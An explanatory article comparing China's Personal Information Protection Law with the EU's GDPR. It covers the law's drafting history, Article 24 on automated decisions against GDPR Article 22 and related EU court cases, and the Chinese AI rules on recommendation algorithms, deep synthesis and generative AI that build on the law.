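# China's Personal Information Protection Law, the GDPR and Chinese AI rules

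## How China came to write a law modelled on the GDPR, up to 2021

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which commentators often call "China's GDPR", is China's general law on what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws between the legislature's short annual sessions, adopted it on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Its 74 articles cover when an organisation may collect personal information, what rights people have over that information, when it may be sent abroad and the penalties for violations. Article 24 covers decisions that computer programs make about people. Parts of China's later rules on artificial intelligence are based on the PIPL.

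The nickname refers to the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which has applied in all member states since May 2018. The GDPR covers almost any use of data about an identifiable person by companies or public authorities. The "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data, needs one of six legal grounds, one of which is the person's consent. The PIPL's counterpart to the controller is the "personal information handler" in *Translation* (Creemers and Webster, 2021), an English version of the law for Stanford University's DigiChina project. Under the GDPR, people can ask to see their data, correct it, have it erased or take it to another service. An independent authority in each member state hears complaints and can impose fines. The text that Chinese drafters had studied was still the law in Europe in June 2026. The European Commission had proposed loosening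 parts of it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the proposal was still before the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The latest compromise text had dropped three of the proposal's four main changes to the GDPR, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

### The regulator and the ranks of Chinese rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's lead regulator for both personal information and online AI services. Li and Chen (2024) point out in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, their study of the law's European roots, that the CAC is both a government agency and a Communist Party office, one organisation with two names.

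China's constitution ranks highest, followed by laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, and then by the administrative regulations of the State Council, the central government's cabinet. Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which bind companies but may not contradict a law or a State Council regulation. Technical committees write recommended standards, which are not binding on their own but fill in detail that the higher texts leave out.

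Article 13 of the PIPL lists the grounds on which a handler may use personal information. Only "laws and administrative regulations" can add to that list, and the CAC's own rules rank below these, so the agency cannot create a new ground by itself. Article 38 lists the routes for sending information abroad, and it does allow the CAC to add new ones by itself.

### From a scholar's draft to a law

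The first draft came from Zhou Hanhua, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who described its history in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). In 2001 the government set up a leading group under Premier Zhu Rongji to spread information technology through the country. By Zhou's account, the State Council's informatization office commissioned his team in 2003, though Li and Chen date the commission to 2005. The team finished its draft in 2005. One reason for the work was that the government was preparing to open its files to the public and had to protect the people who appeared in them. Another was that the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, the GDPR's predecessor, had become influential abroad. Zhou's draft, about a decade older than the GDPR, took principles, individual rights and the idea of a lawful basis from that directive,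 but set separate rules for state bodies and for companies.

The draft stalled for years. Zhou says this was because a government reorganisation in 2008 moved the subject to a bureau inside a ministry, where it had less impetus, and because cloud computing and big data had not caused enough trouble in daily life before 2010 to make a law urgent.

Li and Chen trace how the legislature meanwhile addressed the protection of personal information piece by piece. For two decades Chinese civil law had protected privacy only where the claimant could show damage to reputation; the Tort Liability Law of 2009 removed that requirement. Amendments to the Criminal Law made it a crime, in serious cases, to sell or buy personal information unlawfully. In 2012 the Standing Committee passed a twelve-clause decision on protecting information online, which was at the time the only text on personal information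 with the force of a statute. Its terms were general enough for ministries to base their own rules on it, and the legislature repeated them with hardly any added detail when it revised the consumer law in 2013.

After that, many expected a comprehensive data protection law, but in 2016 the legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law instead. It included rights to correction and deletion and a duty to report breaches, all similar to the European ones. However, it was a security statute that largely left out the public sector and had stricter rules than the GDPR on keeping data in the country. Li and Chen attribute the change of direction to "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine that a state should control its own digital infrastructure without outside interference. China had officially announced this doctrine at its World Internet Conference in 2014.

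Public anger kept a general law under discussion. Zhou recalls the case of Xu Yuyu, a girl from a poor family who had just been admitted to college. Fraudsters who had her personal information took all her tuition money, and her death soon afterwards shocked the country.

In 2017 Wu Xiaoling, a member of the National People's Congress, led another draft. It drew visibly on the newly finished GDPR, with a longer list of individual rights and a right to decide what happens to one's own information. Zhang Xinbao and Ge Xin followed with an expert draft in October 2019. DigiChina (2021), which indexes the law's versions, treats this draft as unofficial but indicative of the debate. Zhang was mainly interested in institutions (certification, an expert advisory committee and government-led pooling of resources), and many of these mechanisms are not in the final law.

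The official stage was quick by comparison. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a running record of the bill, shows that the 11th Standing Committee, which sat from 2008 to 2013, put the bill in the second category of its five-year plan, and that the 13th moved it up to the first. It lists two principal drafters, the legislature's own Legislative Affairs Commission and the general office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. That office is the CAC under its party name, so the agency that now enforces the law helped to write it. The Standing Committee took up a first draft in October 2020 and a second in April 2021, and passed the third that August.

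The April draft put extra duties on large platforms and reversed the burden of proof, so that a handler that causes harm must show it was not at fault. The August text classified information about children under 14 as sensitive, named the constitution as the law's basis and added a right to move one's data to another service. This right closely resembles Article 20 of the GDPR, but DigiChina (2021) also connects it with China's antitrust policy, because platforms had used their stores of user data to hold on to customers.

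### The two texts side by side

| Subject | PIPL | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Reach beyond the border | Art. 3: handlers abroad who offer products or services to people in China, or analyse or assess their activities; laws and administrative regulations can add cases | Art. 3(2): controllers abroad who offer goods or services to people in the EU, or monitor their behaviour there |
| Personal information | Art. 4: information related to an identified or identifiable person, except anonymised information | Art. 4(1): any information relating to an identified or identifiable person |
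| Principles | Arts 5–9 and 19: legality, clear purpose, smallest scope, openness, accuracy, responsibility, shortest storage | Art. 5: the same ground under named principles |
| Consent | Arts 14–16 and 31: informed, voluntary, explicit, open to withdrawal; a parent consents for children under 14 | Arts 4(11), 7 and 8: free, specific, informed, unambiguous, open to withdrawal; for online services a parent consents under 16, or under a lower national age of at least 13 |
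| Individual rights | Arts 44–50: access, copying, transfer, correction, deletion, explanation of the handler's rules | Arts 12–20: access, correction, erasure, restriction, transfer |
| Impact assessment | Arts 55–56: before handling sensitive information, automated decisions, sharing, export and other uses with a major influence on people | Art. 35: before processing that is likely to bring a high risk |
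| Breach notice | Art. 57: immediately, to the authorities and the people affected | Arts 33–34: to the authority within 72 hours where feasible; to the people affected if the risk is high |

The shared principles in the table are weak evidence of copying, because most of them go back to 1980 guidelines from the OECD, a group of rich economies, and to a 1981 Council of Europe convention. The rule on foreign companies is much stronger evidence. Li and Chen found that its two tests first appeared in the Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR, and they found nothing similar in Chinese legislation before the 2020 draft. They also count five conditions for consent that were new in the GDPR, three of which (withdrawal, no forced bundling with a service, and parental consent) have a Chinese counterpart.

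Parts of the PIPL are worded more strictly than the GDPR. Article 16 forbids a handler to refuse service to someone who withholds consent, unless the service needs the information. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, making a service conditional on consent to the use of unneeded data is a factor in deciding whether that consent was freely given. The PIPL also requires "separate consent", meaning consent to one particular use rather than to a general privacy policy, before a handler passes personal information to another handler, publishes it, sends it abroad or processes sensitive information. The law doesn't define the term, which Creemers, Shi and Dudley (2020), in *Translation*, their English version of the first official draft, originally translated as "specific consent" but changed after consultations.

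Courts may also apply different tests to similar legal wording. Chinese and EU courts have both held that a vehicle identification number is not, in principle, personal information. The Guangzhou Internet Court reasoned that anyone was unlikely to identify a person from the number alone, and that combining it with other sources would be hard in practice. The EU's Court of Justice applied its broader test of whether identification is reasonably likely.

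The most consequential gap between the two laws is in the legal grounds for using personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR includes "legitimate interests", which let a company use data without consent, for instance to detect fraud, as long as the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh the company's reasons. Article 13 of the PIPL has no such ground. It allows consent, contracts and staff management, legal duties, emergencies, news reporting in the public interest, information that is already public, and any grounds added by other laws and administrative regulations. Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* (2021) still counts this list as a loosening, since earlier Chinese law had relied almost entirely on consent, and Chinese companies had lobbied for more grounds and got some of what they wanted. A business that would rely on legitimate interests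 in Europe must, in China, use one of the narrower grounds or get each person's consent.

The PIPL defines sensitive information more broadly than the GDPR, though not in every respect. Article 9 of the GDPR has a closed list: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, beliefs, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Article 28 of the PIPL covers any information that could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property if leaked or misused. Its examples include bank accounts, location tracking and all information about children under 14, but not political opinions or union membership. An earlier draft named race and ethnicity, and the Future of Privacy Forum's summary still includes them, but the final text does not. Because the definition is open, a regulator or court could still treat any of these as sensitive.

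The PIPL protects personal information, not "privacy", which is a separate concept in Chinese law with its own provisions in the Civil Code of 2020. The EU also separates privacy from data protection, but it treats both as fundamental rights. The Civil Code makes privacy a civil right and personal information only an interest that the law protects, a lower status that Chinese lawyers argued over while the texts were being drafted.

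The PIPL is less detailed than the GDPR. On the right of access, for example, Article 15 of the GDPR lists eight items that a controller must disclose, and Article 12 normally gives it a month to answer. Article 45 of the PIPL lets people "consult and copy" their information and requires the handler to respond "in a timely manner". DigiChina describes the PIPL as a framework law that sets principles and assigns responsibilities, leaving regulators and standards bodies to supply the rest, which can take years. Regulations on critical infrastructure needed under the Cybersecurity Law came out more than four years after that law took effect. Article 62 of the PIPL leaves the CAC and other departments to fill gaps that include special rules for facial recognition and artificial intelligence.

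The PIPL's maximum fine is higher than the GDPR's as a percentage of revenue. Under Article 66 of the PIPL, a handler that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In grave cases the limit is 50 million yuan (about 7.5 million dollars in 2021) or 5% of annual revenue. Article 83 of the GDPR sets limits of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for breaches of mostly organisational duties, and €20 million or 4% for breaches of the principles, individual rights or transfer rules, whichever sum is higher in each case. Article 66 does not specify whether the 5% applies to worldwide revenue. China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021), which reprints the legislature's own English version, gives only "the previous year's turnover". Article 66 also allows regulators to fine managers personally up to 1 million yuan and temporarily ban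 them from senior posts, while the GDPR's article on fines has no equivalent.

### Two explanations of the likeness

Anu Bradford's "Brussels Effect" is the best-known account of why European rules turn up elsewhere. Companies that want to sell in Europe may also follow European rules in their business outside Europe, whatever local law requires (the de facto effect), and foreign governments may write European rules into their own statutes (the de jure effect). Bradford gives three reasons why governments do this: they want data to flow freely to and from the EU, their international companies already comply, and the GDPR has the prestige of a gold standard.

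Li and Chen find that none of these reasons fits China well. Free data flow would require an "adequacy decision", the EU's finding that a country protects data well enough. Neither side has seriously discussed one, and Li and Chen think it unrealistic given the scale of Chinese state surveillance. Corporate pressure is also an unlikely explanation, because Google and Facebook are gone from the Chinese market and the Chinese state tightly controls Chinese companies in Europe. They also doubt that China followed the EU for prestige, since its government insists so strongly on its sovereignty online. Bradford herself had doubts before the PIPL existed, taking China's use of data for social control as a warning that European rules adopted on paper may mean little in practice.

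Their alternative is "gravity assist", named after the manoeuvre in which a spacecraft swings past a planet to gain speed or change course. On this view, China had tried to protect data through criminal, consumer and cybersecurity law, and then used the GDPR as a template to get a respectable law quickly while pursuing its own goals. Their evidence is mostly textual. The clauses that match the GDPR do not hinder the state's security aims, and those that differ, on who enforces the law and how data may leave the country, serve those aims. The drafters also made European rules vaguer where they might have been too restrictive. For example, the GDPR allows longer storage for archives, research and statistics, whereas under Article 19 of the PIPL any law or administrative regulation can allow it.

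The textual pattern is real, but the strategy behind it is an inference. Li and Chen acknowledge that outsiders can see little of the legislative process. They also waver on prestige as an explanation. They call it especially weak for China, but later write that the EU model prevailed primarily for its "ideational power or regulatory capacity". Two other accounts explain the resemblance without a grand strategy. Zhou, who worked on the law, told DigiChina that countries facing the same problems can reasonably be expected to write similar laws, and that California's privacy act resembles the GDPR too. The Future of Privacy Forum confirms that the drafters used the GDPR as a reference and adds that Chinese lawmakers, who work in a civil law system, often draw on European codes.

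Li and Chen's boldest prediction is that the doctrine of cyber sovereignty will eventually replace the European model in governing how officials and courts read the PIPL. They point to the low legal standing of personal information, to courts that are lenient when individual rights conflict with business freedom and economic growth, and to the PIPL's overlap with the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law of 2021. Article 10 of the PIPL also forbids any handling of personal information that harms national security or the public interest. The prediction is hard to test. The CAC's relaxation of its data export rules in March 2024 might have counted against it, but Li and Chen read the move as one more selective alignment, meant to serve economic recovery and Chinese diplomacy. Disputes in which a person's claim under the PIPL conflicts with a state interest would provide better evidence,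 but they found few published judgments of any kind, and lawsuits against public bodies were rare.

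## Article 24 on automated decisions and the GDPR's Article 22

The closest European counterpart to Article 24 of the PIPL is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts a narrow class of fully automated decisions with serious effects. Article 24 applies to many more decisions, including the pricing of taxi rides, and for most of them it requires a fair result but not human involvement.

### The three paragraphs of Article 24

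Article 73, in Creemers and Webster's translation, defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse or assess a person's behaviour, habits, interests or hobbies, or their financial, health, credit or other status, and making a decision based on the result. This covers a video app that ranks clips by what someone has watched, as well as a credit check. The definition doesn't require the program to act alone, so it probably also covers a refusal that an employee signs after glancing at a score.

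The first paragraph of Article 24 covers every automated decision. The handler must guarantee that the decision-making is transparent and the result fair, and may not treat people unreasonably differently in price or other trading terms. China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) reads Article 24 as rejecting an argument some people in China made before the law passed, that algorithms are a neutral technology and platforms should not answer for their results.

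The second paragraph of Article 24 covers marketing and pushed content, such as news feeds and product suggestions. The handler must offer either an option not based on the person's characteristics or a convenient way to refuse. A shop that lets customers switch off personalised adverts therefore complies even if it never builds a non-personalised version. The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms repeat this duty.

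Only the third paragraph of Article 24 depends on how serious the decision is. When an automated decision has a "major influence" on someone's rights and interests, that person can ask the handler to explain it and can refuse to let the handler decide solely by automated means. The law does not define "major influence" or specify what happens after a refusal. Presumably an employee then looks at the case, but Article 24 does not require the handler to hear the person's side or to reconsider. A handler that rejects a request must give its reason, and Article 50 lets the person sue.

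Articles 55 and 56 of the PIPL require a handler to carry out an impact assessment before any automated decision-making, whatever the stakes. The assessment must cover whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, the effects on individuals and the security risks, and whether the safeguards suit the risk. The handler must keep the report for at least three years. The GDPR's Article 35 is narrower, specifically requiring an assessment where a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. But a European controller that cannot reduce a high risk must consult its regulator before starting, and the PIPL has no such requirement. China Justice Observer pointed out that the law does not settle whether anyone outside the company will see the assessment.

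### "Big data swindling" and the final draft

The April 2021 draft already contained most of Article 24, including its requirements for transparency, fairness, an explanation and ways to opt out. According to DigiChina, the final text of August 2021 added the ban on unreasonable differences in trading terms and required the way to opt out to be "convenient".

The ban responded to public anger over what Chinese consumers call "big data swindling" (大数据杀熟), in which a platform uses customers' data to estimate how much each will pay, and often charges loyal customers more than new ones. The scholar Shazeda Ahmed, quoted by DigiChina, calls it "a mix of dark patterns and dynamic pricing". Dark patterns are designs that steer users into choices against their interest. Several prominent ride-hailing and travel platforms faced such accusations. The same summer, the State Administration for Market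 Regulation (SAMR), which handles consumer protection, proposed two regulations against the practice, so the PIPL gave statutory backing to an effort regulators had already started.

The best-known lawsuit was decided at first instance in July 2021, a month before the law passed. A top-tier member of the travel platform Ctrip had paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room and then learned that the hotel itself was charging 1,377.63 yuan. A district court in Shaoxing, in eastern China, ordered Ctrip to refund the part of the difference it had not yet repaid and to pay her three times the full difference as well. The judgment rested on consumer fraud, since Ctrip had promised its members a discount and shown her an inflated price. The court did not need to find that an algorithm had singled her out, although newspapers treated the ruling as a victory over big data swindling.

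### Article 22 and the two credit cases

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, except where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under any of the exceptions, a controller may base the decision on sensitive data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases.

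Article 22's wording left unclear whether a "right not to be subject to" a decision binds the controller only once the person objects, and who "decides" when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice settled both questions in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. Citing trade secrecy, SCHUFA told the applicant only in general terms how it calculated scores, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, people could not get an explanation, because the agency would not owe them one and the bank would not have the information to give one. The Court also read Article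 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a controller can breach even if nobody has objected.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) concerned what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The Court relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The controller must explain, in a form the person can understand, which procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step meets that standard. Telling the customer how far different data about her would have changed the outcome might be enough. If the company claims that an explanation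 would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal drops the language of a right and lists the cases in which a fully automated decision "may" be made. It also widens the contract exception to cover decisions that a human could have made. EDRi (2026), the European network of digital rights groups, objected that the text moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. That change may matter less than EDRi implies, because the proposal keeps the same three exceptions and still allows automated decisions "only" in those cases. The change to the contract exception matters more. European regulators have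 strictly interpreted the current requirement that an automated decision be "necessary" for a contract, so a bank whose staff could assess loans would struggle to argue that it needs to fully automate those decisions.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states' first compromise text left out the change to Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, does amend the article. It restores the language of a right, but an explanatory recital keeps the Commission's point that a controller may automate a decision a human could also take. The recital adds that the controller should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

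The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, focus on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data, and neither reports what happened to Article 22. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Parliament should have its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions can negotiate only after that, so the 2016 wording and the Court's reading of it still apply.

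### A loan refused by a credit score

A lender's app may reject an applicant within seconds because of a low score. Wang's (2024) *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* describes how developers build such a system. They first choose what to predict, in this case whether the customer will repay. They then collect data on many customers, including online purchases and social network activity, select the features that seem relevant and give each one a weight. A model trained mostly on one group can systematically disadvantage people outside it. Wang's example is Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, which built its systems on data about internet-savvy users and may therefore misjudge customers who do little online.

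In China the applicant can ask for an explanation and insist that the program not decide alone, since being refused a loan would surely count as a major influence in most cases. Article 24 has no exception for contracts or for people who consented earlier, so on paper this right to refuse is broader than the one in Article 22. The applicant can also argue that the result was unfair, whereas Article 22 regulates how a controller may decide and leaves fairness to the GDPR's general principles. But the lender may use the system on every applicant who hasn't objected, and people who don't know that a program rejected them are unlikely to object.

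In the EU, the lender must qualify for one of the three exceptions before it starts using the system. The applicant can then ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it is also fairly clear what a proper explanation must contain. If the score came from an outside agency and the lender drew strongly on it, the agency must comply with Article 22 too. Chinese law is unclear on that situation, because Article 73 requires both an assessment and a decision but does not specify whether one company must do both.

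European law gives this applicant more protection. The EU's AI Act will add separate duties for credit-scoring systems, but an amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

### A dearer room for a regular guest

Suppose a travel app offers a hotel room for 600 yuan to a customer who books every month, and the same room for the same night at 480 yuan to someone who has just installed the app. If the app set the prices by analysing the two customers' habits, the first paragraph of Article 24 applies directly. The regular customer does not have to show that the extra 120 yuan had a major influence on them. It is less clear whether the price difference is "unreasonable". China's antitrust guidelines for platforms, issued in February 2021, accept introductory offers to new users for a reasonable period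 as a justification for unequal terms, and a travel company would surely describe its lower price that way. A discount that continued for months, or a price that rose with each booking, would be harder to defend.

The GDPR gives the customer much less protection. Article 22 applies only if the price affects the person about as seriously as a legal decision would, and a €15 surcharge hardly does. The example of personalised pricing in guidelines by European data protection authorities is a price so high that it effectively shuts someone out of a product or service. The company still needs a legal ground for using the booking history, and Article 21 gives the customer an unconditional right to object to direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, but neither rule forbids the higher price. Since 2022, EU consumer law has required online traders to disclose when they have personalised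 a price by automated means, but it does not require them to change the price.

A Chinese customer who wins a PIPL claim may not receive much money. Article 69 bases compensation on the person's loss or the handler's gain, and both are 120 yuan here. The triple damages in the Ctrip case came from consumer law.

### What has filled in Article 24 since 2021

A recommended national standard, GB/T 45392-2025, gives the most detail on automated decision-making. SAMR and the national standards body issued it on 28 March 2025, and it took effect on 1 October. Its scope and definitions split automated decision-making into two stages (*GB/T 45392-2025 English PDF*, 2025). In the first, "feature generation", a program turns personal information into statements about someone's preferences, occupation, finances, health, education or credit. In the second, a program uses those features to produce a decision.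 The standard sets security requirements for each stage, so a company that only produces scores would have rules for its part of the work, even though the PIPL does not settle its legal position.

The standard also has chapters on impact assessment, training data, human intervention, what to tell people before a decision and how to protect their rights during it. It sets special requirements for uses including credit and insurance, pushed content and marketing, and commercial transactions. MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025) adds that some of these requirements apply to children, the elderly and workers. The standard is not binding, but regulators and outside assessors may use it to judge companies. Many of the companies concerned, including Douyin, Baidu, Alibaba, Ant, JD.com and Ctrip, helped to draft it.

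Binding rules on prices have come from consumer and price regulators. The State Council's regulations implementing the consumer law, in force since July 2024, forbid businesses from charging different prices for the same product under the same conditions without the consumer's knowledge. In December 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, SAMR and the CAC issued rules on the pricing behaviour of internet platforms, which took effect in April 2026 and apply the same principle to prices that platforms set with data and algorithms. These texts are closer to the European duty of disclosure because they prohibit price differences only when the consumer is unaware of them. Article 24 has no such condition, so a platform that openly announces an unreasonable surcharge for loyal customers would still violate the PIPL.

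Court judgments against companies based on Article 24 itself are hard to find, which may be partly because Chinese courts publish few decisions. The closest authority is the Supreme People's Court's first set of guiding cases on data rights, released in 2025. Guiding cases are model judgments that lower courts are expected to consult. MLex's *China's supreme court highlights data-rights cases barring mandatory profiling* (2025) reports that the six cases bar mandatory profiling but allow credit checks. In one, a platform made users fill in a profile before they could use the service and argued that it needed the answers for personalisation. According to Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026), the court found that the core service needed only a phone number and that consent without a genuine way to opt out was invalid. The ruling supports the idea behind Article 24's second paragraph,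 that people may have a service without the personalisation, but the reasoning in Chambers' summary is about necessity and consent, which the PIPL regulates in other articles.

### Can anyone explain a model or prove a price?

One objection to both laws is that their requirements are hard to meet. A modern credit model may combine thousands of features in ways its developers can't describe, and an outsider can rarely tell whether a price was set for one person or changed with demand.

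The European Court's approach to explanations is workable because no one has to describe the model's internal workings. A lender can change one item in an application, such as the income or an old unpaid bill, run the model again and tell the applicant whether the result changes. Chinese courts could read "explain" in Article 24 the same way. However, several different changes might each have reversed the decision, and the company chooses which to mention. The test also shows which inputs affected the result, but not whether the result was fair. Wang describes how inferences can be statistically sound but wrong about an individual, because the model assesses people by traits they share with others in the same risk category.

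Price discrimination is harder to prove, at least for a customer. DigiChina noted in 2021 that the accusations against Chinese platforms came from users who had compared prices, not from anyone who had found code written to discriminate, and it doubted that regulators had the technical capacity to police source code. But regulators do not always need the code. They can open accounts that differ only in their histories, repeatedly request the same hotel room from each at the same moment, and check whether the prices differ consistently. Article 63 also lets officials copy a company's records and inspect its equipment, and the impact assessment should show what the pricing system was meant to do.

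An individual has none of these powers. The PIPL's reversed burden of proof covers only fault, so the customer must still prove the unequal treatment, which is the difficult part. The ban on unfair prices is therefore mainly useful to regulators, and a customer whose evidence is two screenshots will usually do better under consumer law.

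## The AI rules built on the law, 2022 to 2026

On 27 August 2021, a week after the PIPL passed, the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos, products or news stories an app shows. The final version took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", China's official term for media that AI has made or altered, followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI services in August 2023. All three are departmental rules that name the PIPL as part of their legal basis.

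### What it means to rest on a law

A Chinese departmental rule usually opens by listing the higher laws and regulations it is based on. Article 1 of the recommendation rules, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the PIPL and a 2000 State Council regulation on internet services. The deep synthesis rules list the same four. The list proves little by itself, because the PIPL binds an AI company whether or not a later rule mentions it, and Article 1 does not show which clause came from which law.

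Penalties link the AI rules to the PIPL more firmly, because a ministry can impose only small fines on its own authority. Creemers explained in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) that the draft capped fines at 30,000 yuan (about 4,600 dollars) because that had been the limit for ministries since 1996. The State Council raised the general limit to 100,000 yuan in November 2021, and the final rules set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The PIPL's maximum fine of 50 million yuan is 500 times the new limit.

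Under Article 31 of the recommendation rules, regulators impose the small fines only if no law or State Council regulation already penalises the conduct. If one does, they apply that penalty instead. A video app that gives users no way to refuse personalised clips also violates the PIPL, so it risks the PIPL's fines. An app that only fails to register its algorithm faces the small fine and a temporary suspension of updates.

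The generative AI measures set no fines of their own. In AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a translation in an online archive of AI laws, Article 21 provides for penalties under the PIPL, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. If those laws set no penalty for a violation, regulators can warn or publicly criticise the provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. A suspension could easily cost a chatbot company with millions of users more than 100,000 yuan.

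### Recommendation algorithms

Article 17 of the recommendation rules follows Article 24 of the PIPL closely, with some additions. A company that offers no version free of personalisation must provide a switch that turns off algorithmic recommendation, and it must stop the service as soon as someone uses it. The rules also count ranking and search filtering as algorithmic recommendation. Read literally, they would therefore require the switch to cover even a list sorted by popularity, which uses no information about the viewer.

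Users can also choose or delete the tags an app has attached to them, such as "football" or "new parent", though the PIPL does not mention tags. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted in the DigiChina forum that choosing or deleting tags would give users much control. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, relies at least as much on which videos someone watches and for how long as on tags, and Toner could not see how the app would display that information concisely. Toner expected users' only real option to be turning personalisation off, which few would want in an app they use for its recommendations.

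Article 17 requires companies to explain decisions that have a major influence on users, but it omits the PIPL's right to refuse a decision made solely by a program. Users keep that right because the PIPL outranks the rules. Article 16 adds some detail on transparency by requiring companies to publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their recommendation services.

Article 21 repeats the PIPL's ban on unreasonable differences in price and other trading terms, and lists consumers' preferences and buying habits as examples of traits a company may not exploit. Customers gain little from the repetition. The CAC drafted the rules alone, but SAMR, which was already acting against such pricing, co-signed the final version, and that may matter more.

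The draft barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", according to DigiChina's summary of the changes. The final Article 10 dropped that protection and forbids only tags based on unlawful or harmful information, a rule that protects the content of the feed more than the person reading it.

### Consent to a changed face or voice

Article 14 of the deep synthesis rules covers cases such as a face-swap app whose user edits a picture of someone else. A provider whose tools edit faces or voices must prompt its users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) translates the term as "independent consent", while the English summary of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2022) on a legal news site has "separate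 consent". The PIPL uses the same Chinese term for consent to process sensitive information such as biometric data.

If someone uploads a colleague's photo, Article 14 requires the app to remind the user to get the colleague's consent, but not to check whether the colleague agreed. The PIPL exempts people who handle information for personal or family purposes, so a user who makes a private joke may not need consent under that law, although the Civil Code still protects the colleague's likeness. The exemption does not cover the company that processes the face on its servers, and it is unclear whether a reminder is enough to satisfy the company's own duties under the PIPL.

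The rest of the article is a cross-reference requiring training data that includes personal information to comply with the rules on personal information. Article 15 requires a security assessment of tools that generate or edit faces and voices, which overlaps with the impact assessment the PIPL requires for sensitive information. But Article 15 also requires a security assessment of tools for depicting objects or scenes that might affect national security or "the nation's image", even if no personal information is involved.

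### Chatbots and their training data

The generative AI measures depend more on the PIPL than the deep synthesis rules do. Article 9 of the measures makes the provider of a chatbot or image generator a personal information handler wherever personal information is involved, so the provider takes on all of a handler's duties under the PIPL. The measures apply only to services offered to the public. They do not cover a company that trains a model for its own staff, but the PIPL still governs any personal information in the training data.

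Article 7 allows personal information in training data if the person has consented or if another ground in "laws and administrative regulations" applies. The CAC could not have offered developers more, since its own rules cannot add grounds to the PIPL's list. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that the April 2023 draft contained demands a language model might never meet, and singled out the requirement that training data and output be "true and accurate". The final text only requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The clause on personal information hardly changed, which reflects the limit on the CAC's power.

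A developer that collects text from millions of websites cannot ask everyone mentioned there for consent. In Europe, its legal basis would probably be legitimate interests. In China, the most likely basis is that the information is already public. Article 27 of the PIPL allows the use of public information only within a "reasonable scope", lets the person refuse, and requires consent if the use has a major influence on them. The measures do not settle whether training a commercial model on old forum posts is within a reasonable scope.

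Article 11 covers what users type into a chatbot. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, illegally keep inputs and records that identify a user, or illegally pass them on. They must also respond promptly when people use their PIPL rights to see, copy, correct, supplement or delete their information.

Deleting a saved conversation is simple, but removing a fact that a model learned in training may require retraining the model. Under Article 47 of the PIPL, a handler that cannot technically delete information must stop using it except to store and secure it. This rule is hard to apply to a model that is still answering questions, because its answers may draw on the information. The measures do not address this problem.

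### Rules that come from censorship and internet security

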